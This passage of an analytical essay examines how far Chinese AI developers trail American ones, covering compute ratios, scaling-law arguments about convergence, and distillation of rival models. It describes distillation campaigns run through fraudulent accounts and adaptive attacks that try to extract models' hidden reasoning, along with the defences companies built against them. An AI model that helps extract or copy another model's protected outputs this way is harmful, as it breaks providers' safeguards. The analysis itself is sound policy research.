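Nearly all the measured gaps are backward-looking, meaning they are the time since the frontier was where the follower is now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will take to reach the current frontier. The two are equal in the formula because both sides grow at the same rate, but if the follower improves more slowly, the forward-looking gap is longer.

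The forward-looking gap is more relevant to whether a leader has time to use its advantage. scaling01 estimates when Chinese developers will match Mythos Preview, whose capabilities raised serious national security concerns. If Moonshot stays on its own trend, it will do so 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's launch. The trend for the best Chinese models gives 11 months, with a range of roughly 9 to 14. Both estimates are well above K3's backward-looking gap of about five months. In December 2026, eight months after the launch, 80,000 Hours still described a Chinese equivalent as expected "within months".

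The figures for open-weight models have the same problem. A model can match the frontier of a few months ago and still be far behind the current one if the leaders have since made a large jump. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

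The four-month average lag on the ECI corresponds to 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 was among the leading models that AISI tested in April 2026. OpenAI therefore took about eight months to make a gain comparable to the four-month average lag.

### Predicted and measured leads

With a 16-to-1 ratio and G = 15, the formula predicts that Chinese models should be about 12 months behind. The usual measurements put them six to seven months behind. By the same formula, a seven-month lead corresponds to a ratio of only about 5 to 1, so Chinese developers have been performing as though they had roughly three times as much compute as they do.

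The predicted and measured leads agree for some choices of numbers. A 7-to-1 ratio with G = 30 predicts a lead of almost exactly seven months, which matches the measured gap. At G = 15 it predicts about nine months, which matches once ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models are added. But the 7-to-1 ratio compares whole countries. With the 16-to-1 ratio for leading developers and the same two-month correction, the measured lead is still about three months shorter than predicted at G = 15 and about one month shorter at G = 30. If public benchmarks understate the gap between American and Chinese models as much as the private tests suggest they do for open models, that may account for the remaining discrepancy.

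If the discrepancy is real, the most likely cause is the assumption that both sides use equally efficient methods. The Institute for Progress, which predicts a 13-month lead from the same 16-fold ratio, thinks Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation. Alternatively, additional compute may improve models less than it used to, in which case even an accurate ratio would predict too large a lead.

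## Whether extra compute stops mattering as models improve

A leader can stay seven months ahead for years while the lead becomes less valuable. If its model answers 99 percent of questions correctly and the follower's answers 98 percent, few customers will pay much for the difference. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns to compute diminish so strongly that a developer who spends the same small sum every year will eventually have models almost as good as the best.

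### The fixed-budget argument

Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better. According to scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, loss falls towards a floor as effective compute C grows:

L = A C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the floor, A is a constant, and α sets how quickly extra compute reduces the distance to the floor. The paper uses α = 0.155, so halving that distance takes almost 90 times as much compute.

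The "meek" developer in their model spends $1,000 on training every year. The leader also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both get 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year from better chips, and better algorithms make each computation go 2.8 times as far. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year with no increase in spending, while the leader's grows 14-fold. If g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment, and C₀ is the starting compute, the difference in loss after t years is:

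ΔL = A[(g_a g_h)^t C₀]^(−α) − A[(g_a g_h g_i)^t C₀]^(−α)

Both terms shrink towards zero, but the leader's shrinks faster. The gap widens at first, then narrows once the leader has little left to gain. With these numbers, it peaks about 3.3 years after the start. With an older estimate of α, 0.057, it peaks after about 10 years.

People who only want to run models catch up sooner. The paper assumes that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, the slowest decline among the estimates it draws on. At a fixed price per word, users can therefore run larger and larger models, until they can run the best one available.

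The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best ones priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the scores converged quickly. They had no good data on training budgets, so they also sorted open models by size as a rough substitute, and there the gap seemed constant or growing.

A small difference in loss might also hide a large difference in ability. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that models learn separate skills, starting with those used most often to predict the training text. The last improvements in loss would then come from rare skills, which can be valuable. A LessWrong essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, imagines an extreme case in which most of what people mean by AGI depends on a final reduction in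 loss too small to measure. Gundlach and colleagues accept part of this argument. Few tokens in ordinary text involve elementary arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them.

### Meek and mighty metrics

All three of them later joined a paper that narrows the claim. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask which measures of performance lead to convergence and which do not. They consider any measure P that changes smoothly with effective training compute and never falls as compute rises. Two developers start with the same compute, C₀. One multiplies it by a every year and the other by a larger factor, b. P is a meek metric if, for every a and b above 1 and every C₀,

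P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

Otherwise P is a mighty metric. The gap on a mighty metric may grow forever, but it may also settle at a constant size.

On any measure with an upper limit, both developers' scores eventually converge, because they follow the same curve, never fall, and approach the same ceiling. This is true of any test scored from 0 to 100 percent, whatever it tests, so convergence on such a test is poor evidence that the underlying abilities have converged. On MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam for AI models, frontier models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so a model can't legitimately score much higher.

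A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. After t years, the logarithms of the two developers' compute are t ln b + ln C₀ and t ln a + ln C₀. The ratio of these logarithms approaches ln b / ln a, so the gap between the developers in log log C approaches a constant. For any measure that grows more slowly, the gap shrinks to zero.

Very few quantities grow as slowly as log log C. If compute (C) rises from 10^26 to 10^52 operations, its natural logarithm doubles from about 60 to 120, but log log C only rises from 4.1 to 4.8. So in practice, nearly any measure that keeps rising without limit will be mighty.

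The log log C rule also requires that the slope of P against log log C eventually move in only one direction. Otherwise, a capability could stay flat for long stretches and then jump by a fixed amount, with the jumps ever further apart. Its average growth could be slower than log log C, yet the gap would reopen each time the leader jumped before the follower. The rule may therefore not cover important abilities if they arrive as rare breakthroughs.

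Suppose one developer's effective compute grows fourfold a year and another's twentyfold, both starting from C = 1. The table compares them on a bounded score, 1 − C^(−0.15), and on ln C, which has no limit.

| Years | Compute ratio | Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap in score | Gap in ln C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
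| 10 | 9.8 million | 0.875 | 0.989 | 0.11 | 16.1 |
| 20 | 95 trillion | 0.984 | 0.9999 | 0.02 | 32.2 |

The gap in score peaks at about 0.28 after three years and then shrinks until the scores are nearly identical, but the follower falls further behind in time. After 10 years its model is as good as the leader's was 5.4 years earlier, and after 20 years the lag is almost 11 years.

### Two measures of the same ability

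The same ability can look weak or strong depending on how we measure it. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI agents to write code. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. The success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so this engineer will eventually see little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to delegate the longest project that the agent can finish with acceptable reliability, and will keep benefiting from more compute.

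Simple arithmetic connects the two. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln s / ln p

A model that is 99 percent accurate per step has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Raising its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9 percent, extends that to about 693 steps, or ten times as many.

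Sinha and colleagues tested models on a long task by giving them a list of common words, each with a number attached. They named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of those tested without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although the task required no knowledge beyond the list.

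The experiment also showed that the formula is too simple, because p did not stay constant. Models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Making models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering did. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. A follower can adopt a technique like that without matching the leader's chips.

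Accuracy can also be measured by what engineers call the number of nines. A system that is 99 percent reliable has two nines, and one that is 99.9 percent reliable has three. Fogelson and colleagues show that if a task requires T correct tokens and the remaining loss per token is L, the chance of success is e^(−LT), so the error rate is roughly LT when errors are rare. L falls as a power of compute, so each extra nine takes the same multiple of compute. At the growth rates in the table, the leader would gain a nine about every 5 years and the follower about every 11. A company that runs ten million tasks a day would care about the fourth nine, even if one that runs ten might not.

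Fogelson and colleagues illustrate both views with data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human. In their projection, the frontier's task length doubles every seven months from GPT-4 onwards, while a developer with a fixed budget progresses at about 55 percent of that speed. By early 2033, the two models' success rates on four-hour tasks differ by only about 8 percentage points. But the frontier model would have a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person about 14,000 hours, while the fixed-budget model would have the same chance on one that takes about 67 hours. They describe these as stylised estimates, not forecasts, and METR's tasks cover only programming and AI research, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes.

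The seven-month doubling is hard to reconcile with the loss formula. If task length is inversely proportional to the error rate, and the error rate falls only as fast as loss, then 14-fold growth in effective compute would double task length about every 20 months. Task length has actually doubled almost three times as fast. One likely reason is that developers have added trial-and-error training and longer reasoning. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that clear scaling laws exist only for loss on a fixed body of training text. If ability at real tasks responds to compute more strongly than loss does, bounded scores will converge sooner than the loss formula predicts, and the gap in task length will grow faster.

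### Which measure fits a contest for power

No standard benchmark measures how much power a model could give its owner. A commenter in the online discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* complained that researchers lack a "take-over-the-world-ELO", after the chess rating system that predicts who will win. Without such a measure, we have to ask which parts of a contest have a natural ceiling.

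Some abilities matter mainly once they pass a threshold. Fogelson and colleagues mention the ability to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon of mass destruction. Once a follower's model can do that reliably, the leader's better model adds little to that danger. A defender may also need only to reach a threshold, as when five surviving missiles were enough for Sudland to deter Norland. In such cases compute controls delay the follower, but it still reaches the threshold as long as its effective compute keeps growing.

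In direct competition, a leader may keep its advantage even when both sides score almost perfectly on tests. In the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies Elo ratings, each player has a strength γ, and player i beats player j with probability γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). Against a fixed opponent, the win rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so further gains in strength raise it less and less. For example, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion almost as reliably as a supercomputer can, but the supercomputer could still beat the smartphone.

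Suppose the strength of each developer in the table is the inverse of its error rate, or C^0.15. The leader would then win 56 percent of contests after one year, 77 percent after five, 92 percent after ten and 99 percent after twenty, even though the gap in test scores has shrunk to 0.02 by year twenty.

The result depends heavily on how strength grows with compute. With a constant 7-to-1 compute ratio, the leader would win 57 percent of contests if strength were proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15, but 88 percent if it were proportional to compute itself. We do not know the right exponent for war, espionage or commerce, or whether one exists. Strength can also stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a competitor with rapidly growing compute might pull away indefinitely, but note that returns may diminish again as players approach perfect play. Perfect play is harder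 to define in real conflicts because they have no agreed set of moves.

In some contests, being first or best by any margin is enough to win. If a government gives its whole contract to the best model, a tiny lead could win it every time. Luck weakens this effect, because chance will often decide between two models that are almost equal.

The best data on head-to-head competition between models show that gaps are narrowing. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analyzes ratings from LM Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's rating advantage fell by 53 percent over the 10th-ranked model and by 66 percent over the 50th. Developers also improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. Each additional 10 points of gap was associated with 4.8 points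 more improvement at the next release.

These results count against the idea that leaders always pull away in relative contests, but they are weak evidence about power. Many of the models near the top come from well-funded companies, not developers on fixed budgets. As more models enter the ranking, the 50th-best model's score is likely to move closer to the top score even if nobody catches up. Users who vote on everyday questions may also be unable to tell two very good answers apart, whereas an opponent in a cyberattack would exploit any weakness it found.

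Compute also affects more than model quality, because a leader with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model. Fogelson and colleagues analyse how much computing a model uses on each task, but leave open what happens when one actor uses its extra chips to do more tasks.

### How soon, and for whom

The fixed-budget argument fits universities, small companies and criminal groups better than it fits a rival power like China, whose developers are increasing their spending about as fast as their American competitors. If the American compute lead stayed at 7 to 1, the gap in ln C would stay at about 1.9. Bounded scores would still converge, but the absolute gap in task length would keep growing. At METR's seven-month doubling time, a model with a seven-month lead can handle tasks twice as long, which could mean two hours instead of one today and two months instead of one later.

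The theory takes growth in compute as given, which becomes unrealistic over long periods. A leader that started at $1,000 and increased its spending 3.57-fold a year would spend about $113 trillion a year after 20 years, roughly the annual output of the world economy. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the same metrics remain meek if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though convergence takes longer. They also point out that investment depends on revenue. If customers stop paying more for better models, leaders may expand more slowly, and the compute gap could shrink.

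Shared progress could also slow. The two papers assume that hardware improves by 36 to 40 percent a year. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, assumes only 25 percent, or 10 percent if memory chips remain scarce. In the loss formula, the gap eventually halves about every 3.3 years with 40 percent hardware growth and about every 4 years with 10 percent. So slower hardware progress would delay convergence but not prevent it. Secret algorithms could delay it further, because followers would miss some of the progress that the formula treats as shared.

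Gaps on meek metrics grow before they shrink. A leader that could use a short lead to stop its rivals might therefore need only the years around the peak. In the projection based on METR's data, the gap on four-hour tasks peaks at about 47 percentage points around 2028 and does not fall below 10 points until about 2033. Gundlach and colleagues call such a period a "governance window", in which trusted organisations could learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They also warn that this period would let small groups accumulate power.

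## How training on a rival's outputs closes the gap

Chinese developers have stayed closer to the American frontier than would be expected from their supply of chips, and distillation is one of the most likely reasons. A developer distils a rival's model by sending it prompts and using the outputs to train its own model. The rival has already used the compute needed to learn the skills shown in those outputs, so the copier can acquire them with much less.

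Engineers first used the word more narrowly. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, traces it in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* to a 2015 method in which a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token y the probability p(y) and the student gives it q(y), training adjusts the student to minimise

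−Σ p(y) log q(y)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Companies that sell access to their models do not reveal these probabilities. A customer sees only the token the teacher picked, so a rival has to minimise −log q(y) for that one token. Averaged over many samples from the teacher, this comes to the same sum. The student still moves towards the same target, but it needs more examples to get there.

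### From prompts to a trained model

The developer first chooses prompts, which largely determine what skills its model will gain. A developer that wants a better programming assistant sends the teacher programming tasks. It then stores the answers, along with any written reasoning it can see. If the teacher is working as an agent, the developer can also record actions such as file edits and test runs.

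Next, the developer filters the examples. It can run the teacher's programs to see whether they work, or check the teacher's maths answers against known solutions. The developer then trains the student to predict each token of the teacher's output in the remaining examples, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

Developers can also use a stronger model to clean training data and grade their own models' attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes Chinese developers using American models for both. Although almost any model can check a simple sum, only a very capable one can judge whether a student model has rewritten a large program in another language without breaking any of its features.

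Grading matters in reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers at the frontier rely heavily on this stage because they have no better model to imitate. According to the Economist article in the Hindustan Times, American companies now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

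Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because most attempts at a hard problem may fail. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has to generate about 1,000 attempts to get one success to learn from. A student model can instead get a worked solution from its teacher with a single request, and the teacher's owner supplies the chips that generate it. Lambert therefore regards distillation as a way to get more compute that is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips.

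The student still needs its own reinforcement learning because, as Lambert explains, it has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute used in this stage, but distillation can greatly reduce the amount needed. If imitation raises the student's success rate from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the student will find 100 times as many successes in the same number of attempts.

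A student model trained only to imitate its teacher is unlikely to surpass it. Training rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's answers, including any mistakes that filtering misses, and those answers can't demonstrate skills the teacher lacks. Good filtering and further training can take the student past the teacher. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus.

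A rival has a harder time than Anthropic did, because it usually has to wait until the teacher model is publicly available. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reportedly switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. It would still have had to filter the data, train on it and test the result while Anthropic worked on the next model. Chinese equivalents tend to arrive four to six months after a new American model or feature, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

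### What the R1 experiments measured

Some of the best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into smaller ones. It used R1 to produce 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate, and trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on them. The table gives the scores Epoch AI collected. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for school students, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token.

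| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much a student model's score drops with size depends on the test. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scores 10 points lower than one with 32 billion on MATH, but 44 points lower on AIME. On GPQA, which offers four choices per question, the smallest model does only modestly better than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

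Epoch AI estimates that distillation let the student models match a given GPQA score with several times less pre-training compute (the compute for the first, largest stage of training), and a given MATH score with over a hundred times less. Because these results differ so much, Epoch AI is suspicious of any estimate based on one benchmark. The MATH figure is probably too high, because the teacher already scores close to 100 percent and even a much weaker model can score nearly as well.

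Two other cases suggest smaller savings across a broader range of skills. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and users comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. However, the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

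Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could bring a developer close to the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. A company that wanted only a narrow skill could reduce its compute much further. The student model also needs enough capacity to hold what it learns. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's broad range of abilities.

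All of these developers had advantages that a rival lacks. DeepSeek and OpenAI distilled their own models, so they could see all of the teacher's reasoning, which American companies now hide from customers. But a determined rival can collect far more than 4 billion tokens and train a much larger student.

### What Anthropic says Chinese companies collected

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. Toner (2026) noted in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI and Google had reported similar activity by Chinese companies. All three American companies considered this activity a breach of their terms of service, which forbid using their models to build competing ones.

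Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three Chinese companies. MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's exchanges were too few to affect its next major model and were probably the work of a small team. But he estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot, mostly MiniMax, collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which would be enough to improve a model meaningfully. Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion tokens.

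Anthropic's later figures were much larger. In June it attributed 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to operators linked to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another American think tank. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges in the September disclosures to Alibaba alone. The June and September figures may cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

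Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts, and Anthropic has a strong interest in the matter because it sells the model that others are copying and has asked Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. OpenAI's and Google's reports make it less likely that Anthropic has mistaken ordinary use for copying, but both companies have the same commercial interest.

Several of China's leading developers reject the claim that distillation explains their progress, Tom's Hardware reports. In July, Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 was a product of distillation, according to the site's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial and Anthropic's accusation could both be accurate, because Moonshot might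 have collected millions of Claude's answers and still developed most of K3's ability through its own work.

Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, and some overuse the same words and phrases as American models. This is some evidence that they were trained on American models' outputs. Epoch AI describes an analysis of such habits that suggested DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's, but is unsure how much weight to give it. The internet is now full of AI-written text, so a model could pick up another model's habits without its developer intending it.

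Even with exact counts, we would not know how much the data helped. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not go to this trouble if it weren't worthwhile. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but a company would also do it for a small gain if it cost little enough. To measure the gain directly, someone would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders lack both the model and the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

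### How many months distillation is worth

The Institute for Progress has made the most specific estimate. According to ChinaTalk, the institute converts its 16-fold compute ratio into a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has risen with compute in the past. It then uses evidence such as the R1 experiments to estimate that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months, or half the lead, by distilling American models without permission.

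The implied lead in years is L = ln R / ln G, where R is the ratio of effective compute and G is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. A 16-fold ratio gives a 13-month lead if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, close to the 15-fold growth in the earlier worked example. To halve that lead, distillation has to reduce the effective ratio from 16 to 4, its square root. The Institute for Progress therefore treats distillation as equivalent to having four times as many chips.

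A fourfold gain fits Epoch AI's "several-fold", but so do twofold and sixfold gains, and the choice greatly affects the length of the lead. The table shows approximate results for a lead that would otherwise be 13 months.

| Gain from distillation | Months recovered | Remaining lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 | 10 |
| 3-fold | 5 | 8 |
| 4-fold | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 6-fold | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10-fold | 11 | 2 |

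The estimate of 6.5 months leaves a lead close to the observed average, which Epoch AI puts at seven months for Chinese models since 2023. This agreement is weaker support for the estimate than it seems, because anything else that helps Chinese developers, or makes their models look better than they are, would also reduce the observed lead. For example, ChinaTalk adds two months for models that American companies have built but not yet released. The true gap would then be about nine months, and distillation and all other factors would together account for only four months, which would require a gain of a little over twofold.

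The compute ratio matters just as much. With the 7-to-1 ratio for whole countries, the predicted lead is only about nine months, so distillation would have narrowed the gap by two months, or not at all if the true gap is also nine months.

In ChinaTalk's view, 6.5 months understates the total time China gains by following the United States. Followers can also copy research methods and buy specialised training data for much less once it is a few months old. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives a similar figure for distillation alone. The Economist article puts the gap at three to six months, and Khan estimates it could almost double without distillation.

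The history of the gap does not show how much distillation helped to close it. By SCSP's approximate reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 points by November 2025. Most of the exchanges Anthropic has counted took place in 2026, too late to explain the largest narrowing. Earlier distillation might explain it, since OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning from OpenAI's models to build R1. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot show how much of the gains came from Chinese engineering and how much from distillation.

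The R1 experiments are also hard to convert into an estimate in months. They measured savings in pre-training compute for small models, whereas the 16-to-1 ratio covers all of developers' compute, including what they use for experiments and reinforcement learning. A fourfold saving in one stage might mean a much smaller saving overall, or a larger one if good examples let a developer skip experiments.

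Distillation may keep student models a certain time behind the newest teacher, the time needed to collect data and train, rather than multiply a developer's compute by a fixed amount. The lead would then depend more on the length of that delay than on the ratio of chips. If the American compute advantage grew from 16-fold to 50-fold, the lead would grow from 6.5 months to about 12 if distillation were worth a constant fourfold gain in compute, but would stay at 6.5 months if the delay were constant. The delay could not stay constant forever, because a developer with too little compute could not train a student large enough to keep up.

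### Why the effect may be smaller

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese models, or that anyone can easily express its effect as a number of months. Reinforcement learning now matters more for the best models, and Chinese developers' published research shows they are very good at it. Using Claude's answers to improve a model is also a research problem, since data from a strong teacher model sometimes makes a student model worse.

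Distilled examples mostly give reinforcement learning a good starting point, and a developer can manage without them. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without them, using reinforcement learning alone. This was less efficient and produced a less polished model, but it worked. Once a model can solve some of the problems, the main difficulties are finding varied tasks and building graders that the model cannot trick, and a developer has to solve those for itself.

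Chinese developers could also pay people to write training examples, as American companies already do. They have plenty of experts to hire, and may use Claude mainly because it is cheaper and faster. CNAS notes that China's industry for this kind of data is underdeveloped, and suggests that its developers may depend on distillation instead. But the industry may just as easily be underdeveloped because distillation is cheap, in which case it could grow quickly if distillation were no longer possible. Losing access to Claude would then set Chinese developers back only temporarily.

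In an internal study, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw only what customers normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, it was ahead only when the models could use the most compute tested, and behind when they had less. So further training can erase much of the benefit of seeing the exact reasoning, although the advantage at the highest compute setting may be the one that matters for hard tasks.

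ByteDance's experience, by contrast, suggests that distillation helps developers keep up. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil outside models. LatePost, a Chinese technology publication, paraphrased him as saying that distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but that "it will be difficult to truly surpass". Zhang admitted that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. ByteDance is one of China's richest technology companies, so if it falls behind without distillation, smaller developers probably would too. However, he did not say how far behind it was falling, and The Information reported that ByteDance also made the decision to avoid angering the White House.

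### The defences of autumn 2026

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. This reasoning is the text Claude writes while working towards an answer, and Anthropic considers it the most valuable material for training a copy. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company now restricts more tightly where records of that reasoning can go, screens requests for attempts to extract it, and bans or limits persistent offenders. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts and that its screening wrongly flags fewer than one request in 1,000. Anthropic also accused Zhipu of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, and Zhipu did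 not immediately respond.

OpenAI announced similar results in November. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes testing its models with automated attacks that adapted to the defences. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the success rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Fudan University in Shanghai says this role was not part of the group's publicly stated agenda.

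These figures come from the companies' own measurements, and Anthropic can only count the distillation it detects. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences and does not know how long they will hold against new techniques.

Even a 99 percent reduction could leave a useful amount of data. If distillers lost 90 to 99 percent of the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Lambert estimated for February, they would still have between 1.5 and 40 billion. DeepSeek used about 4 billion for its R1 experiments. The comparison is rough, because matching a frontier model takes far more than that and Lambert's estimate covers all the text, not only the reasoning. But distillers with fewer examples can also choose them more carefully.

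Hiding a model's reasoning protects some skills better than others. In mathematics, the final answer may be a single number, and nearly everything worth learning is in the steps that led to it. In programming, customers need to see the code and most of the actions the model takes on their computers. A rival can test that code, train on the versions that work and then continue with reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk reports that researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and that student models improved greatly when trained on this reconstructed reasoning.

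Both students in OpenAI's study learned from the teacher. Even if the companies hid their models' reasoning perfectly, a rival could still learn as the second student did, and that student sometimes did better than the first. To stop distillation altogether, the companies would have to restrict who can use their models, which Lambert thinks no leading developer will risk. Once one Chinese company has distilled an American model and released the weights of its own, others can distil that one freely.

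The defences might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to the Economist article. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, but honest customers sometimes have to pay too. Some developers have had to rewrite their software to work with the new restrictions.

The next few Chinese releases should test the 6.5-month estimate better than the R1 experiments did. If the Institute for Progress is right and the defences hold, the gap should grow towards 13 months as the data Chinese developers have already collected becomes outdated. If Lambert is right, the gap should change much less. However, the American limits on renting chips abroad took effect within weeks of the new defences and should also widen the gap, which will make the two effects hard to separate.

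## How algorithmic progress spreads and whom it helps most

A follower can do more each year with the same chips, even without a rival's outputs to train on, because better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The leader benefits from the same improvements and has more chips to apply them to. Algorithmic progress therefore narrows a compute lead only if the follower gains more from it than the leader does.

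People use the term "algorithmic progress" for three different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the extra capability that the best developers get from a fixed amount of compute. Diffusion is the spread of methods from one developer to another. Catch-up progress can be much faster than frontier progress because followers can learn from existing models that are more capable than their own.

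### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how an improvement can spread a capability widely and still leave the leader ahead. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions rise over time, as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. At the same time, a given amount of spending buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

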